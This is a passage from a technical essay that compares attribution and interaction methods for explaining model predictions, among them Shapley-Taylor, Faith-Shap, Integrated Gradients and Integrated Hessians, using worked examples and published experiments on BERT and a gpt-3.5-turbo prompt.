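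One of the two free weights applies to triples, and the shared model has no three-feature terms. The other determines how the 12 units are divided between single features and pairs. If each single feature gets z units, efficiency requires each pair to get 2 − 2z/3. The interaction distribution axiom sets z to 0, and the best fit sets it to −2.4. n-Shapley values take the pair score of 4 from the Shapley interaction index, so z is −3.

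Positive values of z are also possible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn develop a scheme called Augmented Recursive Shapley from a footnote by Dhamdhere and colleagues, which mentions the idea of applying the Shapley value twice. The first application splits the four-way term equally among the four features, and the second splits each feature's share equally among the four again. This makes sixteen equal portions, one for each ordered choice of two features. A single feature gets the one portion where it is chosen both times, or 0.75 units, and a pair gets two portions, or 1.5 units. On its own, this method would also split the term of {1,2}, so the augmented version first assigns every term of order at most k to its own set.

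The next table shows each scheme's shares of the four-way term, the error in reconstructing v(S) from the scores, and the weighted squared error that Faith-Shap minimises.

| Scheme at order 2 | Each single | Each pair | Error, one feature present | Error, two | Error, three | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Recursive Shapley | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 6.75 | 52.9 |
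| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 39 |
| Faith-Shap | −2.4 | 3.6 | −2.4 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| n-Shapley values | −3 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

Suppose someone reports the true 4, 2 and 6 and assigns zero to the remaining sets. This list reproduces v(S) for fifteen of the sixteen sets and misses only the full set, by 12. Efficiency requires the value for the full set to be correct. Shapley-Taylor meets this requirement but introduces errors on ten other sets. Faith-Shap introduces errors on fourteen, though they are smaller on average. The requirement is reasonable because the full set is the prediction the user asked about, but these are a lot of errors to accept for one correct value.

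(Recovery does not depend on efficiency here. If the fit counts all sixteen sets equally and need not be exact anywhere, the result is an index that Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. It satisfies the condition on merged features from the previous section in place of efficiency. On the shared model its scores for non-empty sets sum to 18, yet it also returns every term exactly when no term has order above 2.)

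### The case against Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues object that the interaction distribution axiom "inordinately favors" interactions of the maximum order, which in their view makes the scores worse both below order k and at order k. Below order k, the score of a set S depends only on what S does when no other feature is present, so it does not reflect what happens in larger groups. The scores at order k then have to account for all the larger interactions, which they cannot do accurately.

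They illustrate this with a game for eleven people. A person working alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces 1 unit per person, less p for every pair in the group, because two people may fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues expect a good explanation to give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. These are the results at order 2:

| Scheme | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
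|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

When p = 0.2, the full group produces 0, so Shapley-Taylor has nothing to divide and every score is 0. These scores don't reflect that smaller groups still produce something. When p = 0.1, a group of six produces 4.5 units. The Faith-Shap scores for those six people and their fifteen pairs add up to about 4.4, while the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 1.5.

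Faith-Shap clearly summarizes how the game usually goes better than Shapley-Taylor does, but its scores look nothing like the game's interaction terms. A person alone produces 0, so each person's term is 0, as Shapley-Taylor reports. Two people together produce 1.9 when p = 0.1, so each pair's term is 1.9, but Faith-Shap gives each pair a small negative score. The terms of larger groups alternate in sign and grow, from −3 for each group of three to −11 for the full group. Neither scheme recovers the pair terms, and neither is guaranteed to when the game has interactions of every order up to eleven.

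Their other example is a family business with wind turbines. A single member who joins earns 3 units, because the family already owns a turbine. If two or more join, each must pay for a new turbine, and the price per turbine falls as the order grows. (The printed formula has a sign error, but the reported scores fit a value of 2s − 2 ln(s + 1) for s ≥ 2 members.) Shapley-Taylor gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29. Faith-Shap gives each member 1.20 and each pair 0.07, and this positive pair score agrees with the growing returns in larger groups.

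Both games have an exception for a person acting alone. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 takes its individual scores from that case, so the examples are about as unfavourable to it as possible. They still show a real weakness, because a feature's effect in isolation need not resemble its effect alongside other features.

### The case against Faith-Shap

An example from Dhamdhere and colleagues favours the other side. Take the model

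x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃

with all inputs at 1 and baseline values of 0. They expect each feature to score 1, and the three pairs to share c equally. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 does exactly this. They use the model to criticise the Shapley interaction index, which gives the pairs 3c/2 in total and, once someone corrects the sum, gives the single features negative scores for large c.

The objection also applies to Faith-Shap, which agrees with n-Shapley values on three-way terms. For c = 12, Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair 4, while Faith-Shap gives each feature −1 and each pair 6. The problem is milder in the shared model, where Faith-Shap gives feature 2 a score of −0.4. As with n-Shapley values, a reader learns nothing about feature 2 from this score until they add the pair scores to it.

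The charge that Shapley-Taylor favours the top order also looks odd, because Faith-Shap assigns more to that order. On the shared model, Shapley-Taylor assigns all 12 units of the four-way term to pairs, while Faith-Shap assigns 21.6 to pairs and subtracts 9.6 from the single features. Faith-Shap assigns more than the whole term to pairs whenever the term has more than two features.

The two indices differ most sharply on the majority function. With three features, it outputs 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Its terms are 0 for each feature, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three together. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each feature and 0 to each pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it intuitively reasonable that majority functions should be "all about interaction", and only Shapley-Taylor gives that result.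 However, Faith-Shap fits the function better overall. When two features are present, the Faith-Shap scores sum to 2/3 and the Shapley-Taylor scores to 1/3, compared with a true value of 1.

The integral formulas in *Faith-Shap* help to explain why the pair scores differ. Each index averages the pair's joint effect over x, where x is again the probability that each feature outside the pair is present. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of x equally. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 uses the density 2(1 − x), which gives more weight to cases where few other features are present. Faith-Shap uses 6x(1 − x), which is highest when about half of them are present. The four-way term adds 12x² to a pair's joint effect, which averages to 4 under the Shapley interaction index, 2 under Shapley-Taylor and 3.6 under Faith-Shap.

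Shapley-Taylor's score stays closer to the pair's own term, while Faith-Shap's better reflects how the pair interacts when a more typical set of other features is present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the emphasis on sets of size k an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the goal. They suggest top-distributing schemes for finding strong interactions of a given size, and doubt that one best method exists. For a user who cares about identifiability, Shapley-Taylor has a further advantage that the grades do not reflect: on every model, the score of each set smaller than k equals that set's own term. With Faith-Shap, a single high-order term can change the score of every scored subset of its features.

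### Experiments with trained models

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to three models, mostly to see whether the pair scores made sense. One was a convolutional network for film reviews, which they examined on a hundred test sentences, replacing a missing word's encoding with zeros. The word pairs with large scores included cases of negation and cases where one word strengthened another, as "both" does for "inspiring". In one review, "crisp" gained weight from the "A" before it, although "A" by itself had almost no effect. They attribute this to "crisp" appearing at the start of the review.

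The next model was a random forest that predicted house prices from thirteen features, with 385 houses for training and 121 for testing. A missing feature took its average value in the training data. Most of the influential pairs behaved as substitutes, so when the predicted price was below average, the single features had negative scores and their pairs had positive ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. The last model answered questions about short passages, and the pair scores showed which words in the question it had matched to words in the passage, such as "percentage" to "percent".

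These findings are sensible, but they include no comparison of the index with an alternative. For the two language tasks, Dhamdhere and colleagues also had to use Integrated Gradients to select a small set of influential words before computing interactions. This step could exclude words that matter only in combination with others.

Tsai and colleagues compared the indices using BERT, a language model they had trained to judge film reviews from their first two sentences, which it did correctly 82% of the time. At order 2, they estimated the scores for each review from 4,000 subsets of its words. In a review containing "I have Never forgot this movie", Faith-Shap gave "Never" −0.163, "forgot" −0.254 and the pair 0.818. Shapley-Taylor gave the pair 1.077. Both indices and the Shapley interaction index generally picked out similar pairs.

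The disagreement was about the scores for single words. Tsai and colleagues dismiss these Shapley-Taylor scores as trivial, since each is the difference between the model's output for a one-word review and for an empty one. The criticism is reasonable, because few people want to know how a model would rate the review "forgot". However, under this baseline that score is exactly the word's interaction term, and the Möbius score would be the same. The criticism therefore also applies to identifiability, at least where removing almost everything leaves an input that the model was never meant to handle.

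Tsai and colleagues' lists of the fifteen largest scores seem to support them, but they may have left single words out of two of the lists. For the same review, the Faith-Shap list has eleven single words and four pairs, while the Shapley-Taylor list has only pairs. The list for the Shapley interaction index also has only pairs, although its single-word scores are ordinary Shapley values and some of them ought to be large.

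They also measured how many model evaluations each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001. They used 50 fifteen-word reviews and a bank marketing dataset with seventeen features, for which they could compute the true scores from all subsets.

| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
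| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The gap is large, but part of it may come from the estimators rather than the indices. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a regression that pushes small scores towards zero, and the other two indices by sampling random orderings of the features. They also left out scores below the top order, which need the fewest model runs under Shapley-Taylor. At order 2, each single-feature score needs one run besides the baseline.

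Even with 4,000 subsets per review, the Faith-Shap scores were not very stable. *Faith-Shap* reports two values for "only good" in the same negative review, −0.375 in the main text and −0.243 in the appendix. Three of the other four highlighted pairs also have two different values, including "appalling waste" (0.357 and 0.257). Sampling error is a likely explanation for these differences, which are big enough to change the ranking of the pairs.

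## Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians

All the schemes so far use only the model's outputs on mixed inputs. For neural networks, standard software can also compute how fast the output changes with each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use these derivatives in Integrated Gradients, which scores single features. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) trace the method to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

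### A straight path to the input

Suppose we move all the features from their baseline values to their input values at the same time, along a straight line. After a fraction t of the way, the model receives x′ + t(x − x′). The score of feature i adds up the change in output that comes from feature i's own movement:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, integrated from 0 to 1

The derivative is the slope of the output with respect to xᵢ at that point on the path, and the factor in front is the total change in xᵢ along the path.

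Completeness (efficiency) follows from the chain rule. Let g(t) be the model's output at a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Its slope g′(t) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each term in this sum integrates from 0 to 1 to give one feature's score, so the scores add up to the integral of g′(t), which is g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′).

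On the shared model, all four features equal t along the path. The slope in x₁ is 4 + 6t + 12t³, which integrates to 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The slope in x₂ is 2 + 6t + 12t³, which integrates to 8, and the slopes in x₃ and x₄ are both 12t³, which integrates to 3. These four integrals equal the Shapley values and sum to 24. The slopes at the input alone are 22, 20, 12 and 12, which sum to 66 instead.

### Shares in proportion to powers

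Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on the shared model because each of its terms is a product of first powers. They differ on x₁²x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). On the straight path (t,t), the slope in x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², so Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a score of 2/3. The slope in x₂ is x₁² = t², so feature 2 gets 1/3. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients divides any product of powers (a monomial) among its features in proportion to their exponents.

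Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the more extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2,2), where feature 1 gets 100/101 of the total, and they consider this much more equitable than an equal split. But for someone who asks what the absence of each feature would do, the equal split seems the better answer, because the product is 0 if either feature is at baseline, whatever the exponents.

Using intermediate values also weakens identifiability. Adding the term 60x₂(x₁ − x₁²) to the shared model leaves the value function unchanged because, like the term 30(x₁ − x₁²) in the section on the Shapley value, it is 0 whenever x₁ is 0 or 1. But it isn't 0 along the path. Its x₁x₂ part adds 30 to the scores of features 1 and 2, and its x₁²x₂ part subtracts 40 from feature 1 and 20 from feature 2. The scores become 0, 18, 3 and 3. They still sum to 24, but feature 1 now scores 0 even though it adds at least 4 to every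 set of features it joins.

One defense of Integrated Gradients is that the new model does treat the two features differently at intermediate values. Still, Integrated Gradients has recovery up to order 1 only for models with no interactions anywhere on the path, whereas the Shapley value has it whenever the interaction terms are 0 at the input being explained.

### Why this path and no other

The proof of completeness holds for any piecewise smooth path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight one. Every such path therefore gives an efficient method, and so does any average over such paths. The Shapley value is the average over the n! paths that move one feature at a time.

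Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a theorem that, for smooth models, an attribution method is an average over monotone paths if and only if it satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity. Along a monotone path, each feature moves in only one direction. Non-decreasing positivity means that no feature gets a negative score if the model's output never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input.

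Lerma and Lucas found paths other than the straight one that treat interchangeable features alike, which disproved Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's claim that only the straight path does. Their paths are straight when the two features have equal input values and equal baseline values, which is the only case the symmetry condition covers, and bend otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct the claim by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is rescaled or shifted, as in converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions.

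Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterise Integrated Gradients without assuming a path. One such characterisation uses proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Investors follow the same rule when they share a return according to the money they put in, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it makes more sense for investors than for the inputs of a model.

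Integrated Gradients also requires the function's partial derivatives to exist along nearly all of the path. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the path runs along the kink where x₁ = x₂, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it. The Shapley value is still defined in this case and gives each feature 1/2.

### Integrated Gradients applied twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend the method to pairs. The score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so we can apply Integrated Gradients to that function and ask how much of it comes from feature j. Call the result Γ(i,j). For two different features it is

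Γ(i,j) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫∫ st · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt, with s and t both running from 0 to 1

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. Γ(i,j) and Γ(j,i) are equal for models with continuous second derivatives, and their sum is the score of the pair. The score of a single feature is Γ(i,i), which contains an extra term with the first derivative. Janizek and colleagues call Γ(i,i) the feature's main effect, which is its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions with all other features.

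For the term x₁x₂, Integrated Hessians counts half of the interaction as main effects. The first application of Integrated Gradients gives each feature x₁x₂/2. The second splits each half equally, so Γ(1,1), Γ(1,2), Γ(2,1) and Γ(2,2) are all x₁x₂/4. Each feature therefore has a main effect of x₁x₂/4, and the pair gets x₁x₂/2, although neither feature has any effect alone.

The four-way term of the shared model is divided as it was when we applied the Shapley value twice, with 0.75 units for each single feature and 1.5 for each pair. The scores are:

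| Set | From 4x₁ and 2x₂ | From 6x₁x₂ | From 12x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| {2} | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| {3} and {4}, each | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| each of the other five pairs | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Integrated Hessians scores sum to 24, so the method is efficient. Without the four-way term, top-term recovery requires a score of 6 for {1,2}, but Integrated Hessians gives it 3. The Shapley interaction index satisfies top-term recovery, but its scores sum to 54, so it is not efficient.

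Half is also the most that a pair can get from a single monomial in two features. With exponents a and b, the pair's share is 2ab/(a + b)², which falls as the exponents become more unequal. For the term x₁x₂² in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, the pair gets 4/9. Feature 2 also gets 4/9 as a main effect, even though it has no effect by itself, and feature 1 gets the remaining 1/9.

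The same leak appears in a trained network. *Metagame* describes a 760-parameter transformer that learned to add and subtract integers between −9 and 9. A minus sign should have no effect of its own until a number follows it, but Integrated Hessians assigns it one.

### Networks with kinks

The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network.

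A single unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that is positive, and 0 otherwise, shows why this is necessary. At (1,1) with baseline (0,0), it outputs 1 with both features present and 0 with either one alone, so its only nonzero interaction term is 1 for the pair. Applying the formulas directly to its derivatives gives each feature about 0.15 and the pair 0, for a total of about 0.31 instead of 1. With a very sharp SoftPlus, the scores approach 0.33 for each feature and 0.35 for the pair. Smoothing restores the total, but about two thirds of the interaction still goes to the single features.

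### Finding interactions and measuring them

Janizek and colleagues mostly want to know which pairs of features interact and in which direction, and Integrated Hessians is more convincing for that purpose. They use the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, and Integrated Gradients gives both features 0. Integrated Hessians gives the pair a negative interaction. If XOR is written as the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the interaction term is −2 when both features are on. The pair scores −1, which has the right sign but half the size.

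In another example, two sentiment models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly rated it positive, and its score for the pair "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network rated the sentence negative, and its pair scores were mostly negative, including the one for "movie" and "bad".

They also simulated data with ten features and a label made up of twenty pairwise interactions. They then removed interactions in order of score and retrained the network to see how quickly its error grew. They report that Integrated Hessians beat the existing methods on all five kinds of interaction tested, although in the caption to their main result they exclude an estimate of the Shapley interaction index from this claim. That estimate was far slower and would have taken about 1,000 hours to score 1,000 inputs with 500 features.

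This test uses only the ranking of the pairs. The ranking can change because pairs lose different fractions of their terms, depending on the exponents. In the model 2x₁⁹x₂ + x₃x₄ with all inputs at 1, the pair {1,2} has a term of 2 and scores 0.36. The pair {3,4} has a term of 1 but scores 0.5, so the weaker interaction ranks first.

### Hierarchical efficiency

The best defence of these scores is that they explain the first-order scores. For feature 1 of the shared model, add its main effect to half the score of each pair that contains it:

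6.25 + (4.5 + 1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 10

This is its Integrated Gradients score. The same sum gives 8 for feature 2 and 3 for each of the others. *Metagame* calls this property hierarchical efficiency. It holds because the second application of Integrated Gradients is also complete and feature i's score is 0 at the baseline, so the second application divides up the whole score.

This is useful to someone who already has the first-order scores and wants to know where they come from. For example, if feature 3 has a score of 3, they can learn that 2.25 of it comes from pairs. Ordinary efficiency also follows, because the first-order scores sum to the full difference.

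However, hierarchical efficiency doesn't require main effects to contain interactions. *Metagame* proves that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also have this property relative to the Shapley value. For example, Shapley-Taylor gives feature 1 a score of 4 and its pairs scores of 8, 2 and 2, and 4 + (8 + 2 + 2)/2 is again 10. All three methods also have recovery up to order 2, so Integrated Hessians loses identifiability without gaining any hierarchical efficiency.

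### More than two applications

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats each attribution as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. If Aᵢ is the operator that turns a model into the Integrated Gradients score of feature i, then AᵢAⱼ gives the Integrated Hessians scores, AᵢAⱼAₖ gives third-order scores, and so on. The operators can be applied in any order, and summing the second-order scores over all j gives the first-order score of i.

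They tested the idea on data with eight features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The true function was

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

They drew 500 samples with some added noise and fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model. Computing the first-order scores directly gave approximately the same results as adding up the second-order scores. The second- and third-order scores also showed the expected pattern of feature interactions.

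This is evidence that the method finds the structure, but not that the scores equal the terms. Butler and colleagues report no figures for the size of the terms, and their "ground truth" consists of the same operators applied to the true function, so agreement with it shows that the Gaussian process learned the function well. Even if it learned the function perfectly, the second-order score of {5,6} would be half of x₅x₆, and {1,2} would get 2/9 of 3x₁x₂x₃, although the function has no term in those two features alone.

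Further applications reduce this loss for small terms. To get one score for a set, we add up the results of all sequences of operators that use exactly its features, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do. For a product of first powers, the share that reaches the term's own set is then the proportion of sequences in which every feature of the term appears, counting only sequences drawn from those features:

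| Features in the term | 2 applications | 3 applications | 4 applications | 10 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 99.8% |
| 3 | not scored | 22.2% | 44.4% | 94.8% |
| 4 | not scored | not scored | 9.4% | 78.1% |

Applying Integrated Gradients four times to the shared model assigns the set {1,2,3,4} only 1.125 of its 12 units, while n-Shapley values of order 4 assign it all 12. With more applications, the result gets closer to the true terms but never reaches them, and ten applications involve tenth derivatives of the model.

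Butler and colleagues also compared three houses from a set of Taipei property valuations. Distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude seemed to act jointly in all three. The true interactions in this data are unknown, so the example can suggest groups of interacting features but cannot be used to check their scores.

### Choosing what happens to a monomial

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show how much freedom remains to design a better method. They consider analytic models, which equal their Taylor series around the baseline. They add a continuity condition, which requires the scores for the Taylor polynomials to approach the scores for the model as the number of terms grows.

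If a method satisfies linearity and this continuity condition, its scores for monomials determine all its other scores. A Taylor polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so linearity gives its scores, and continuity gives the model's scores as their limit. Integrated Gradients is the only such method for single features that shares each monomial in proportion to its exponents. The theorem doesn't prove that this is the right way to share a monomial. The Shapley value also meets both conditions, but it shares each monomial equally among the features in it.

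For identifiability, the result reduces a question about all smooth models to one about monomials, which are products of powers of the features. Each monomial involves a specific set of features, so an order-2 method should attribute each monomial in one or two features entirely to the set it involves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn construct two methods that do this.

The first, augmented Integrated Hessians, makes the same correction as Augmented Recursive Shapley and applies Integrated Hessians only to terms of three or more features. The second, Sum of Powers, also starts by assigning each term of one or two features to its own set, but it divides larger monomials only among pairs. A pair's share grows with the sum of its two exponents. For x₁²x₂x₃, the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} get 3/8 each and {2,3} gets 1/4, while Shapley-Taylor would give each pair 1/3.

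| Method, on the shared model | {1} | {2} | {3} and {4}, each | {1,2} | Other pairs, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 6.25 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 4.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum of Powers | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

All three lists sum to 24. The last two methods return 4, 2 and 6 once we delete the four-way term.

*Metagame* derives Sum of Powers differently, in a way that also explains the leak. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients a second time, varying feature i together with all the others, so part of feature i's score is attributed back to feature i. *Metagame* instead keeps feature i at its input value and computes how the presence of the other features changes its score. For x₁x₂ at (1,1), the Integrated Gradients score of feature 1 is 0 without feature 2 and 1/2 with it, so feature 1 has a main effect of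 0 and feature 2 contributes 1/2 to its score. Swapping the two features gives another 1/2, for a total of 1 assigned to the pair.

With more features, this method computes a Shapley value over the other features for each feature it explains, so it requires the averaging over subsets that Integrated Gradients avoids.

### Postulates about Taylor terms

Other researchers state their requirements directly for the terms of the Taylor series. Deng and colleagues, who described fourteen attribution methods as ways of dividing such terms, also propose principles for dividing them fairly. *TaylorPODA* (2025) builds on their work with three postulates for scores of single features:

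- Precision: a term that involves only one feature goes entirely to that feature.
- Federation: a term that involves several features goes only to those features.
- Zero discrepancy: the scores add up to the whole difference to be explained.

Together, efficiency and identifiability require a method to assign every term exactly once and only to the features it contains. Multiplying each feature's slope at the input by its change from the baseline fails this requirement, because for x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero it gives feature 1 the whole term and feature 2 twice the term. Scoring each feature by how much the output drops when we remove it also fails, because both features of x₁x₂ get the full term.

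For methods that use fixed shares of each term, the postulates are equivalent to efficiency and the dummy axiom. Precision then follows from the other two postulates, because a term with one feature can only be attributed to that feature. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all three, so the postulates don't determine whether to divide a term equally among its features or in proportion to their exponents. *TaylorPODA* lets users adjust the shares within a term to suit their task.

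The same conditions are too weak for scores assigned to pairs of features. Integrated Hessians assigns every term once, and only to sets of the term's own features, but it gives the pair {1,2} half of 6x₁x₂, while identifiability requires all of it.

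## A three-sentence prompt scored by five methods

Users of a commercial language model can usually see its outputs but not its derivatives, so they can compute the scores based on v but not Integrated Gradients. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld used such scores in a 2023 experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI then offered through its ChatGPT API. The model is long outdated, so the experiment is best read as an early illustration of how the methods differ, and it provides little evidence about current language models. The researchers warn that the numbers may not be replicable because the model is closed, and they treat the comparison of methods as the point.

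The task was to take the last letter of each word in a name and join them, so that "Waldo Schmidt" gives "ot". The prompt included one worked example, for "Bill Gates", in the chain-of-thought style, which spells out the steps before the answer. The steps took three sentences:

1. The last letter of "Bill" is "l".
2. The last letter of "Gates" is "s".
3. Concatenating them is "ls".

Each of these sentences is a feature, and deleting the sentence makes the feature absent. The question about Bill Gates and the closing line "The answer is ls" stayed in every version. The baseline is therefore a worked example with its question and answer but no steps.

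Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld tested the model on the first 100 names in the dataset and scored each response 1 if it contained the correct letters and 0 otherwise. If this was a plain text search, some responses may have passed by accident, since "ot" also appears in "not". They then averaged the scores over the 77 names that the model got wrong without the three sentences, which makes the baseline output exactly 0. With all three sentences present, the model got all 77 right, so the total to attribute is exactly 1.

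### What a sentence does alone and what its removal costs

Two of the five methods are new here. The total indirect effect comes from causal mediation analysis and measures how much the output falls when one feature is removed from the full input:

TIE(i) = v(all features) − v(all features except i) = Σ d(T), summed over all T that contain i

Its counterpart, the pure indirect effect, is the value of the feature alone, v({i}), which is also its Möbius score. On the shared four-feature model, the total indirect effects are 22, 20, 12 and 12, which sum to 66, and the pure indirect effects are 4, 2, 0 and 0, which sum to 6. Neither method is efficient, because efficient scores would sum to 24. The pure indirect effect returns every single-feature term exactly, while the total indirect effect also adds every interaction that involves the feature.

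*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces ArchAttribute, which scores a set S by v(S), the value of the whole set alone. In the shared model, {1,2} scores 12, although its interaction term is 6, because the score also includes the separate effects of features 1 and 2. ArchAttribute therefore fails even top-term recovery for sets of two or more features.

### Five methods and five totals

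Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld report these scores, to which the last column adds the sums:

| Method | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius score | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.571 | −0.987 | −0.571 | −0.558 | 0.558 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.193 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.193 | −0.708 | −0.292 | −0.279 | 0.558 | 0.279 |
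| Total indirect effect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| ArchAttribute | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.558 |

The ArchAttribute row is the easiest to read, because its scores are the model's accuracy on the 77 names. The model got all 77 right with sentence 1 alone, 76 with sentence 2 alone and 44 with sentence 3 alone. With any two sentences, it got all 77 right.

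The Möbius scores sum to 2.558 for the single sentences, −2.116 for the pairs and 0.558 for all three, for a total of 1.000. The Shapley value divides each score equally among the sentences it covers. Sentence 1, for example, gets 1.000 − 0.987/2 − 0.571/2 + 0.558/3 = 0.407.

The Shapley interaction index starts from these Shapley values, which already account for the whole unit, and then adds −1.279 for the pairs and 0.558 for the triple. On the shared model, this double counting made the total too large. Here it makes the total too small, because the pair scores are negative. (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld remark that the index treats the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} almost equally. Their own numbers fit {1,3} and {2,3} instead.)

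The total indirect effect is zero for every sentence because the other two always suffice. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call it "entirely uninformative" and blame the way it assigns each interaction in full to every sentence involved. That seems too harsh. The zeros are useless as shares of the prediction, but they show that no single sentence is necessary, which would help anyone trying to shorten the prompt.

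ArchAttribute's total of 6.558 is the sum of seven accuracies. It includes the success of sentence 1 four times, once for each set that contains the sentence.

### When ArchAttribute adds up

Tsang and colleagues nevertheless claim completeness for ArchAttribute, and their proof is correct, but it covers a narrower case in which the model is a constant plus several functions of non-overlapping groups of features. If only one group is present, the other groups' functions keep their baseline values and cancel out of v. The group's score is then the change in its own function, and these changes sum to f(x) − f(x′).

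Without its four-way term, the shared model has this form, with groups {1,2}, {3} and {4}. Their scores are 12, 0 and 0, which sum to the output's rise of 12. With the four-way term, the interactions {1,2} and {1,2,3,4} overlap. Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping interactions into one group, which here contains all four features and scores 24. This matches the output's total rise but no longer distinguishes between the features' contributions.

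Merging also leaves the prompt with a single group, which scores 1.000, because every pair of sentences has a non-zero Möbius score. Adding up all seven scores is not part of ArchAttribute as proposed, and it breaks the condition that the groups be disjoint. Even the scores of disjoint groups may not sum to 1.000. Those of {1,2} and {3} sum to 1.571 because sentence 3 interacts with the other two.

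Tsang and colleagues also prove that the loss from removing a group satisfies completeness under the same condition. Groups that do not interact get the same score from either method. One method scores the prompt's three sentences 1.000, 0.987 and 0.571, and the other scores all three zero, so the sentences must interact heavily.

### Efficiency is all that the table can test

The Möbius scores also determine what other schemes would return. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index leaves the single scores unchanged and adds a third of the three-way score to each pair. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values, which agree on three-way terms, add half of it to each pair and subtract a sixth from each single sentence:

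| Scheme at order 2 | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.571 | −0.801 | −0.385 | −0.372 | 1.000 |
| Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values | 0.907 | 0.894 | 0.478 | −0.708 | −0.292 | −0.279 | 1.000 |

Both rows are efficient, and the experiment doesn't give a reason to choose one over the other. Checking efficiency requires only the total, which is known to be 1. Checking identifiability requires knowing the model's interaction terms from another source, such as the formula of the shared model, and nobody has a usable formula for gpt-3.5-turbo. The Möbius row contains the interaction terms, but the earlier proof guarantees this for every value function, so comparing the other rows with it would repeat the algebra without adding evidence.

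### Negative scores and saturation

All three pairs of sentences have negative Möbius scores because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. Sentence 1 or sentence 2 alone produces a success almost every time, so nearly the whole effect of one duplicates that of the other.

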